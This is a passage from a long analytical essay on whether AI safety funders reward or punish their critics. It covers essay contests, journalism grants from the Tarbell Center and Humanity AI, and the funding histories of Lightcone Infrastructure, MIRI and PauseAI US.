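None of this covers a researcher at a non-profit who wants to criticise the foundation that funds the non-profit. The foundation isn't the researcher's employer, and declining to renew a grant isn't a dismissal. Most such critics also wouldn't have a crime or an imminent danger to report. They usually think that the funder has backed the wrong people or is too close to an AI company, and the funder can lawfully ignore them.

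## Does paying for criticism change decisions?

Several funders have paid people to criticize them, mostly through prizes for essays already written. A salary or a grant lasting several years lets a critic keep writing even if the first essay offended someone. Prizes have left a clearer public record, and it shows which kinds of criticism a funder can easily use.

### Three contests

Three large contests opened within a year of each other. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, ran one of them. It doesn't work on AI, but it comes from the same movement and knew most precisely what it wanted people to criticise.

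| | EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | Change Our Mind Contest | AI Worldviews Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and others | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy |
| Opened | June 2022 | September 2022 | March 2023 |
| Asked for | Errors in the movement's work or ideas | Mistakes in GiveWell's calculations | Arguments about two probabilities |
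| Judges | A panel that included several people from CEA | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy staff |
| Entries | 341 | 49 | 135 |
| Prizes | $120,000 | $119,500 | $225,000 |
| Largest prize | $25,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The first contest had the widest scope. Lizka, Joshua and Fin, in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), argued that people probably produce too little good criticism, given its value. The organisers set aside $100,000, according to *Announcing a contest*, and ended up awarding more. At least two judges scored every entry. An entry could win with a few strong supporters, because the panel didn't want to reward only essays that nobody objected to.

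Alex Bates won $25,000 for rebuilding GiveWell's model of how much good each charity does per dollar, and for a companion piece on handling uncertainty. Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for reviewing a well-known forecast by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra of when transformative AI would arrive. Lukas Gloor also received $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to value people who may never exist. These three received 54% of the prize money.

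People who criticised how organisations were run won smaller prizes. An anonymous author got $5,000 for a review of CEA's work with local groups and other communities, which found understaffing and too few evaluations. Another anonymous author got $5,000 for criticising Animal Charity Evaluators, and Nuño Sempere got $5,000 for a critique of the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. The judges liked that he chose an important target, but at least one thought he insinuated more about Open Philanthropy's motives than the evidence allowed.

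So people won money for criticising the dominant funder and the contest's host. Judges with a conflict of interest recused themselves in several of these cases.

### When the funder has a spreadsheet

The clearest change in a funder's decisions came from a critique that nobody had commissioned. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, criticised GiveWell's estimate of what children gain from treatment for parasitic worms. GiveWell assumed that treatment would raise the children's later earnings by a constant amount, but the researchers argued that the benefit fades. They calculated that this would cut the total economic benefit by 60% and put nearly all the recommended deworming charities below GiveWell's bar for funding, according to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*.

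GiveWell accepted part of the argument. It expected to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought an earlier correction would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. It paid the institute $20,000 and opened the contest partly because of this exchange.

Such a correction could move money without anyone having to admit to bad faith or resign. GiveWell's funding bar at the time was 10, on a scale that compares charities with giving poor people cash. Suppose it had rated a deworming programme at 12. Cutting that rating by 10% would leave it at 10.8, and the programme would keep its funding, but a 30% cut would leave it at 8.4, and the money would go elsewhere.

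The contest entries had smaller effects. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won $20,000 for examining GiveWell's analysis of chlorine dispensers for drinking water. GiveWell expected their work to change its estimate by roughly 5% to 10%, but rejected their suggestion to include one more trial because it found the results implausible. Noah Haber won $20,000 for showing that a funder who always backs the highest estimate will tend to favour uncertain projects whose estimates are too high by chance. GiveWell said this might change its general approach to uncertainty, and later published a post on its plans to do so, listed in the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* index.

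GiveWell didn't expect the entries to change which charities it recommended. But one of its researchers read all 49, identified 100 suggestions, and recorded whether GiveWell would look further into each one and how urgently, which is more attention than most anonymous critics can count on.

The contest's scope was deliberately narrow. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell explained that criticism of existing calculations would be fairly easy to judge and especially likely to affect upcoming decisions. GiveWell hadn't run a contest before and wanted to keep the work manageable. This is reasonable, but the scope excluded arguments that GiveWell had the wrong leaders or had misunderstood its purpose.

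### Paying sceptics about AI risk

Open Philanthropy ran a contest about beliefs that justified much of its spending. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on either the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges looked for considerations that changed their own beliefs, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

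The judges gave prizes to essays that didn't flatter them. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared $50,000 for arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope also won $50,000, for criticizing an argument from evolution that an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems had less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned (pretending to share their developers' goals) by default.

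If these authors were right, Open Philanthropy was giving AI risk too much attention or too much money. But when a reader asked how the contest had changed its views, Schukraft replied that the winning essays hadn't changed the judges' views much. The judges had looked for the best challenges to their opinions, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. He also said that staff disagreed with each other and that other employees might have chosen different winners.

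Open Philanthropy hasn't attributed any later grant or refusal to the contest, so outsiders can't tell which funding decisions, if any, it changed. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety has also grown enormously. Neither fact means that the judges ignored the essays. Someone can learn a lot from an argument and still reject it, and AI has advanced quickly enough since 2023 to give the judges other reasons for concern.

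A better example of paying for dissent is the separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which Schukraft reported in the same announcement, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The institute had run a tournament on existential risks, and Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its opinions about AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, it recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

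The institute could hire people with that money. This example doesn't show whether a critic of Open Philanthropy's conduct would get the same treatment, because the institute had collected forecasts, not complaints about grantmakers.

### Who picks the winners

A funder that chooses the judges can decide which criticism to reward. It can pay well for a corrected number or an elegant argument, give nothing to an essay that questions its authority, and then cite the prizes as proof that it is open to criticism.

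Zvi Mowshowitz made a version of this objection in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then listed 21 assumptions he thought were built into the contest's rules. In his view, an entrant would already have to accept much of the movement's outlook to do well. The panel gave him $1,000, though many of its members disagreed with him. By definition they all had a conflict of interest, and at least one recused themselves. The award could be evidence of openness or a cheap way to defuse the complaint, and $1,000 is too small a sum to show which.

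Sven Rone's essay warning about depending on cryptocurrency billionaires is a more serious case, because it won nothing. One judge later listed it among the entries worth highlighting. The judge had hesitated to include it and didn't agree with all of it, but thought that relying on a few sources of money was an important risk. A commenter on the results, apparently unaware of the essay, wrote that it would have been interesting to see someone question the movement's lack of curiosity about Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. FTX collapsed the next month.

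We shouldn't expect the panel to have foreseen the fraud, since the essay was about conflicts of interest, and far richer and better-informed investors missed the fraud too. But the judges of a contest about the movement's mistakes had a warning about its second-largest donor, and they preferred 31 other entries. According to a forum user in *Prizes for EA red teaming*, FTX had also funded the contest. If so, any prize for the essay would have come from the donor whose money it described as dangerous to take.

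On the other hand, independent judges may be unable to act on a critique they admire. The deworming critique won a prize from each kind of judge. The CEA panel, which had no control over GiveWell's grants, gave it $1,000. GiveWell gave it $20,000 and began changing the estimate. The critics needed GiveWell to read their work, and a contest with no connection to GiveWell couldn't have replaced that.

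The winners are evidence for both arguments, but for different kinds of criticism. Funders can judge criticism of their calculations fairly well, since anyone can check whether the funder fixed the error. They can also reward people who disagree with their beliefs, as Open Philanthropy did. They find it much harder to judge criticism of their power or their friends, so independent judges matter most for that kind.

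One of the CEA contest's smaller awards suggests a way to combine private and public criticism. Sempere won $1,000 for a second critique, which he had sent privately to the organisation concerned. The organisers encouraged him to report within 12 months how it had responded, or to publish the critique if it hadn't dealt with the main points. This gave the organisation a chance to fix the problem without embarrassment and a reason to follow through. But the organisers didn't name the organisation, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether it acted.

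### Nobody can live on prizes

The researcher in the earlier example has a $200,000 budget and a one-in-five chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of $40,000. No single prize in the 2022 contests would have covered that. Even at Gooen's much lower estimate of a 3% chance, the expected loss is $6,000, more than Sempere won for criticising Open Philanthropy's spending.

Entrants also have to write the essay before they know whether they will win. On average, the CEA contest paid about $350 per entry, Open Philanthropy's about $1,700, and GiveWell's about $2,000.

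Bates won $55,000 in prizes in about a year. He received $25,000 from the CEA panel and $5,000 from GiveWell for the same review of GiveWell's model, and $25,000 from Open Philanthropy for an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk. He described himself as a relative outsider to the movement, so he probably didn't have a grant to lose. Prizes may mainly benefit people like him, because they draw in good critics from outside but give people who already depend on the funder little reason to risk criticizing it.

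Reserving a fixed share of funding for critical work would have addressed this, but no AI safety funder appears to have tried it. At 1%, Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 would have provided about $4 million, enough to pay 40 critics $100,000 each for a year, though someone would still have had to decide who counted as a critic. The AI Worldviews Contest's total prize money would have paid two critics at that rate, with a little left over.

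### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, is the largest lasting funder of outside scrutiny in this field. The center says its fellows receive up to $70,000 for a year that includes nine months in a newsroom such as Bloomberg or *The Guardian*. It also gives reporters small grants, offers residencies to experienced journalists, and publishes the news outlet *Transformer*.

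In late 2025 the Tarbell Center was planning a $500,000 pilot to fund whole newsrooms. By October 2026 the plan had grown into a pledge of $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

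Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it and Tallinn 8%. If Coefficient Giving left, the other ten would have to give nine times as much as they do now to keep the total the same.

None of the 11 donors is an AI company, and neither are the few other small donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. But Tarbell doesn't seem to have published a rule against taking company money, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested in Anthropic.

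Tarbell has turned away money on principle at least once. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over FTX's collapse. This was about 0.1% of what Tarbell had received, so returning it was easy, whereas refusing Coefficient Giving's money would mean closing most of the organisation.

Newsrooms can also get money from the companies they cover. Richard Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimated that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes screening donors. He thinks that refusing a donor makes people doubt that the newsroom could cover that donor fairly, and suggests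 that it approves of the donors it accepts.

### Who picks the reporters

Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and the host newsrooms edit their work. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* similarly promises independence from funders.

The safeguards have visibly worked at least once. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which paid the fellow's salary.

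This example comes from a hostile article, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Without a comparison to other reporters on the same beat, this is weak evidence of influence. The review also counted stories about deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are not among effective altruists' main causes.

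*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, published in a partisan newsletter, makes a better argument. It compares Tarbell to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint, but only hires painters whose work the patron already likes. It calls this "selection power", which leaves no trace in any single article because nobody has to edit anything, and editorial independence does not protect against it.

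To test this, the author applied for a Tarbell grant as a defender of data centres and predicted a refusal. The test proves very little, because any funder might refuse an applicant who had just accused it of buying opinions. Tarbell's own recruitment notices are stronger evidence. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described the ideal applicants as people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell asked instead for people thinking deeply about AI's implications. Tarbell told the Examiner's readers, through its website, that it didn't select for ideology, a claim that fits poorly with the 2025 notice and better with the 2026 one.

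Tarbell uses a panel of working journalists, including editors from outside the movement, to judge its grants to reporters. Creative Writing News lists Casey Newton and an editor at *The Wall Street Journal* among the judges. Newton's podcast then received the first of the new institutional grants. Nothing suggests that he had a say in that decision, but Tarbell would do well to explain how it was made.

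Some testimony suggests that Tarbell's reporters aren't soft on people in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that they had often asked him critical questions, had read his papers, and made far fewer mistakes than most reporters he dealt with. He also gave Tarbell $10,000 from his regranting budget, so he was funding people who might write about him.

Still, Tarbell mainly asks for reporting on subjects other than AI safety's funders. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, listed the subjects for that summer's grants of up to $20,000: AI companies, politics, governments and militaries, jobs, China, and explanatory journalism. A reporter could probably present an investigation of Coefficient Giving's influence as a story about politics. But they would be asking for money from an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds almost entirely, and would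 have to guess whether Tarbell would object. Tarbell has made it easier for reporters to afford to criticise AI companies, but it is much less clear that it has done the same for criticism of the people who fund AI safety.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten American foundations outside effective altruism launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Members include the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Packard and Mozilla foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described their aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' control over the technology's future.

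An average of $100 million a year would put the coalition level with Macroscopic, one of the larger AI safety funders. Only part of the money goes through a common fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*. The fund's first grants, in 2026, totaled $8 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each, plus $3 million for AI Civics, a project to give communities a voice in how people build and use AI. Another $10 million was for an open call that summer.

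Several of the grants pay for criticism of AI companies. The AI Now Institute received money for research on holding the industry accountable for its effects on workers, the climate and government. TechEquity got funding for similar work on the economy. Other grants went to less adversarial groups, such as the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and campaigners.

None of the grants has criticism of AI safety as its stated purpose, but at least one supports a prominent critic. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, has argued for years that effective altruism's money distorts AI research and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Her institute received $500,000 to connect researchers who work with communities. She can keep criticizing Moskovitz's grantees without asking him or Tallinn for money,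 and the grant didn't require her to enter an essay contest.

Her position is hard for someone inside AI safety to copy. A researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving has backed the wrong alignment projects has little to offer Humanity AI, a coalition interested in democracy, education, labour and culture. The coalition might well see the researcher and Coefficient Giving as part of the same movement. Humanity AI would therefore raise r in the earlier formula very little for that researcher, even though its money is independent of both Moskovitz and Tallinn.

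It could help a journalist much more. The Pulitzer Center received $500,000 to train and equip reporters who cover AI, so a reporter who wants to investigate Coefficient Giving can now apply there instead of to Tarbell.

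## What happened to the funding of people who dissented

A reporter with a grant from outside the field can criticise Coefficient Giving without risking their salary. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had more at stake because they disagreed with the largest funder in their own field. Lightcone and the Institute used to receive money from Open Philanthropy and apparently no longer do. Elmore never received its support. It isn't clear that criticism was the reason in any of the three cases.

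### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a website that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years, according to a copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. That is $2.25 million a year, about what Lightcone then spent in an average year, excluding construction at Lighthaven.

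Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists the next grants, which were $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. That other work included Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had hoped would attract new donors to the field. He later complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his attempts to diversify the field's funding and had discouraged him from making them. A reader thought it more natural for Jaan Tallinn to pay for a programme that gave away his own money, and Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's decision wasn't crazy. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy's staff might have dissuaded Habryka.

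In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas. It didn't publish a list, so readers pieced one together from what they had heard. The list included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, and the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve how they reason. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone's account that Good Ventures wouldn't fund a project that did almost any "rationality community building", even if there was a strong case for it on other grounds. Pollock found this far more explicit than Good Ventures' own announcement, in which he thought it said little beyond that it was overstretched.

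Habryka and Moskovitz explain the decision differently. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast from May 2025, Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a good project that posed little risk to Moskovitz's reputation might not get funded unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided and said they had invited Open Philanthropy to respond. One of them, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, later became an evaluator on Habryka's platform.

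Moskovitz had given his own account in the 2024 forum discussion. He at first called a similar guess of Habryka's basically right, then took this back because he felt readers had reduced everything to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence constrained him more than money did, and that he had cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain. He also objected to rationalists' tendency to judge an idea separately from the person who holds it, which he thought made room for people he didn't want to support. He had tried to address this grant by grant, but couldn't tell from his first impression of a grant how it would turn out. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

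Alexander Berger, replying for Open Philanthropy in the same discussion, confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision itself and hadn't deferred to his staff on the costs and benefits. Habryka insisted that the staff could no longer make a good number of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed that the shift was "non-trivial" but thought that calling it "huge" was a judgement call.

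Under either explanation, a project that the staff admire can lose its funding because the donor doesn't want to answer for it. But neither man said Lightcone lost its grant for criticising anybody. Groups that help shrimp and wild animals lost funding in the same withdrawal, apparently without having quarrelled with Moskovitz.

Poor results don't explain it well either. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work what had helped them, and used the answers to estimate how much each organisation had spent per unit of impact. Habryka published some of the results in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, his fundraising appeal of late 2024. The estimate for LessWrong was $46, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. By this measure LessWrong was one of the best things Open Philanthropy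 funded, though Habryka was choosing numbers that helped his appeal, and the survey was only one of many inputs Open Philanthropy used.

The timing also makes retaliation hard to establish. Habryka had criticised Open Philanthropy before 2024, but one of his harshest public statements came after the withdrawal, when he told Moskovitz that Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grants were, taken together, "quite bad for the world". People who have already lost a grant have less reason to hold back, so if a funder's loudest critics don't have its money, some of them may have become more outspoken because they lost it.

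### How Lightcone replaced the money

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next 12 months. Habryka wrote that its past funders largely could no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with Lightcone's cost-effectiveness. FTX's bankruptcy estate had also sued Lightcone. Habryka wouldn't ask the Long-Term Future Fund for help because he was one of its managers.

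The public appeal raised at least $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $1.3 million in 2025, and a few regrantors gave smaller sums. Lightcone also has a $16.5 million property that it can rent out for events, an asset very few critics have. It expected rentals to bring in about $2.8 million in the year after the appeal.

So Lightcone's r in the earlier formula was fairly high. But it had gone from two-year grants to yearly appeals, and a year later it was asking the public for about $2 million more.

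Nearly all of Moskovitz's later money for Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, would go to applicants, so it does not restore the lost grant. Moskovitz tentatively planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. *Lightcone Commons* lists the platform's fee as 3%, with a discount for large donors, so Lightcone would earn at most $300,000 of that.

The gift is still good evidence that Moskovitz can work with someone who attacks him, because Habryka hadn't softened his criticism. Shortly before the launch, Habryka told Chen that Coefficient Giving had largely abandoned its commitment to cost-effectiveness, and that many of its grants now served to protect its funders' brand and reputation.

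Good Ventures has also reversed part of the 2024 withdrawal. In October 2025 Berger announced that it would again consider work on the moral standing of AI systems, along with more AI policy work on the political right and some research on humanity's long-term prospects. He didn't mention the rationality community.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The institute spent most of its history on technical research and now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Habryka once wrote that, of the people he would credit with creating or shaping the field, he couldn't think of any who could still get money from Open Philanthropy. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as one example. He overstated at least part of this. He also cited the Alignment Research Center, though he attributed that case to conflicts of interest, and Luke Muehlhauser later said that Open Philanthropy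 had funded the center before and would be willing to again.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about the institute long before the campaign. When it made its first grant to the institute in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about the institute's research, but it kept giving. CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous commenter quoting the institute, mentions a two-year grant of $7.7 million in April 2020, which Open Philanthropy made with Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have announced another grant to the institute since.

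A two-year grant from April 2020 would have run out around April 2022. Yudkowsky's call in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs came in March 2023, and the institute made public advocacy its priority after that, so Open Philanthropy can't have let the grant lapse to punish the campaign. It could have been reacting to Yudkowsky's late-2021 attack on its forecasts, but its old reservations about the research are a simpler explanation.

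The institute had also become rich, so it may never have asked for a renewal. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. Together the gifts were about 2.6 times the size of the 2020 grant. The anonymous donor let the institute spend $2.5 million a year through 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025, so it had a dependable income during the years in which it moved from research to campaigning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation followed in 2025.

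Muehlhauser, who ran the institute before he joined Open Philanthropy, has written that people who share its view should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly". This is generous of a grantmaker who thinks those people are overconfident. But his encouragement didn't provide funding, and the institute could follow his advice because it had money from other people.

### PauseAI US

Elmore spent about a decade organising for effective altruism at Harvard and working at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. She wrote in late 2025 that campaigning for a pause in AI development had forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community that had been like an extended family to her.

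In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA and please donate to PauseAI US*, she accused Open Philanthropy of giving her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She said she now knew it had lied to her because it served Anthropic's interests. She didn't say what the reasons were or how she learned the real one, so readers can't judge either.

Elmore had previously given a more ordinary explanation for some of her difficulties. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she told forum users that many common charitable funders exclude political organisations like hers. American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying, and many grantmakers avoid it altogether. This could explain why a funder refused her even if it had no wish to protect Anthropic, but it wouldn't explain why the funder gave misleading reasons, if it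 did.

The connections she worries about are real. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, was still at Open Philanthropy in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. But a funder could share Muehlhauser's low opinion of the AI companies' precautions and still think street protests won't work, or that asking for a pause will make smaller reforms harder to win.

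Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have answered her in public. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeated the accusation in 2026 and printed a statement from Coefficient Giving, but the statement was about its work with other donors.

One forum user, who had worked on an advocacy project with one of her staff, thought her attacks were driving away sympathetic people. Another thought an angry tone could attract people who were tired of the movement's manners. A third asked for evidence of what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost. Donors could have the same doubts, so even if a funder with no ties to Anthropic refused to fund her, we couldn't tell from the refusal whether it objected to her opinions, her tone or her results.

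Elmore denied that PauseAI US was struggling to raise money. Its budget was $440,000 a year for a staff of three, and she wanted to raise $1 million in 2026. She named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its many funders, and thought its funding was probably more diverse than that of most charities in the movement.

Her early supporters were fewer than that suggests. Lightspeed Grants backed her campaign in 2023. Manifund's *PauseAI US* shows withdrawals of $100,000, which matches the tax filings, and a single donor gave $90,000 of it. That gift would cover about a fifth of her later annual budget. Replacing it would have taken 900 people giving $100 each.

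### Critics who kept or gained money

A few people have criticised a funder and then received its money, or at least not lost it. One example is Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In one article, Transformer repeated Elmore's accusation and warned that Coefficient Giving had an outsized influence on AI safety research. It argued that new donors would correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots only if they didn't defer to it. Transformer disclosed the funding in the article, and there is no sign that it lost any. But the criticism was mild. Transformer also credited Coefficient Giving with acknowledging the problem, and the harshest words in the article were Elmore's.

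The Forecasting Research Institute won a prize and large grants after challenging Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI risk, though not its conduct. Habryka gained money from Tallinn after criticising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, when Tallinn offered to fund the platform Habryka was building as an alternative. Habryka had objected to the fund's block on speculation grants for advocacy groups, and had told Chen that the fund was risk-averse and its application extremely difficult and confusing. However, he had blamed the fund's managers, not Tallinn.

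| Critic | Criticised | Earlier funding | What changed | Funder's stated reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Open Philanthropy's grants and dominance | $4.5m over two years from Open Philanthropy (2022) | Exit grant for most projects in 2023, then Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 | Too little conviction and attention, and objections to the rationality community | Tallinn, public appeals, regrantors and event income |
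| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI companies and Open Philanthropy's forecasts | $7.7m over two years from Open Philanthropy and Delo (2020) | No later grant announced | None found | Cryptocurrency gifts, then Tallinn |
| PauseAI US | AI companies and Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic | None from Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy declined to support a pause | Given privately; Elmore calls it a lie | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals |
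| Habryka, for Lightcone Commons | Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's managers | None for this platform | About $5m from Moskovitz and up to $10m from Tallinn, to give away | None found | Not needed |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving's influence | Mainly Coefficient Giving | No known loss | None needed | Not needed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI risk | None for its tournament | $75,000 prize and $6.3m in grants | Best recent challenge to its opinions | Not needed |

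Most of the critics who did well had disputed a funder's beliefs or politely criticised its influence. Habryka is the exception, and he received Moskovitz's money only to pass on to other people. The table has no clear case of a grantee who depended on a funder for a salary, accused that funder by name of misconduct, and then got a renewal.

### The critics nobody can count

Six cases can't show how often funders retaliate. If a funder rejected 80% of new applicants at random, any three critics who applied would all be rejected about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). To find out whether critics do worse, someone would have to compare them with similar applicants who kept quiet, and only the funders have the list of applicants.

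The cases that become public aren't a fair sample either. Suppose 100 grantees have a serious criticism of their funder. Sixty keep it to themselves and 40 publish. Of those 40, 20 lose their grants, and 15 of those 20 leave the field. An outsider who later counts the critics still in the field finds 25, 20 of whom have kept their grants, and concludes that 80% of critics keep their funding. The true figure is 50%, and the outsider doesn't know about the 60 who kept quiet.

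Public accounts can also overstate retaliation. Critics who lose a grant have a reason to write about it, while those who get a routine renewal rarely do. If 20 critics complain about being refused and only five of the 20 who kept their funding mention it, retaliation will look much more common than it is.

The discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal is a small example of this gap between public and private criticism. One reader had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another replied that grantees tended to see Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single source of money, and that he had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with praise.

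### What the survivors had

Tallinn has supported all three organisations that went without Open Philanthropy's money, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Besides his gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Buterin supplied most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth with a donation in 2021. Habryka has argued that LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar projects helped to bring donors such as Tallinn and Buterin into the field. If so, these organisations could fall back on donors who had known and admired their work for years, an option that a researcher who started two years ago doesn't have.

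Relying on Tallinn for funding also carries risks. According to Habryka, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recently adopted a rule that permanently bans applicants for anything that remotely resembles advocating violence, even a joke in which a fictional character does so. He thought rules like this had a chilling effect and invited political prosecutions. Only he has described the rule in these terms, and a fund has good reasons to avoid violent campaigners. But an activist who loses Tallinn's support over a tasteless joke may not find another funder.

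The survivors were also well known before they lost or failed to get funding. Yudkowsky had been writing about AI risk for about two decades, Habryka ran the website where much of the field argued, and Elmore had been a prominent organiser. Fame makes a public appeal possible because strangers will give to someone whose work they have read. Lightcone also had a building to rent out, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had cryptocurrency. Elmore had neither, and she suffered the most personally of the three.

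None of them relied on a university post for protection. Critics outside the field more often have that protection. For example, David Thorstad and Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has written scathingly about effective altruism, both hold university posts and so don't depend on Coefficient Giving grants for their income.

Most people who live on AI safety grants have no famous name, building, endowment or professorship. One of them, who worked at an organisation with significant funding from Open Philanthropy, wrote on the forum that people in the movement post from throwaway accounts mainly because of funding and the possibility of blacklists. The writer admitted that it was hard to prove the blacklists existed.

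## Does money from AI company staff create a new dependence?

Thousands of new donors might help critics who lack a famous name or rental income more than any reform of the existing funds would. Many of those donors are about to come from Anthropic. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its founders and about half its staff have promised stock to charity. Critics will have far more people to ask for money, but many critics will be asking for money that comes from a company they want to criticise.

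The older fortunes also depend partly on Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in it early. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their shares into a non-profit, and Moskovitz says the couple get no personal benefit from them. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the donated shares were at most 0.8% of the company. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so 0.8% would be worth $12 billion. That is more than the $10.1 billion in assets on Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, though the real stake may be much smaller. The number of donors can therefore grow while more and more of their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

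### How much money there is

In March 2026, Transformer estimated what Anthropic's seven co-founders might give away. Each held roughly 1.8% of the company and had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and investors had just valued the company at $380 billion:

7 × 1.8% × 80% × $380bn ≈ $38bn

Transformer rounded along the way and got $37.8 billion.

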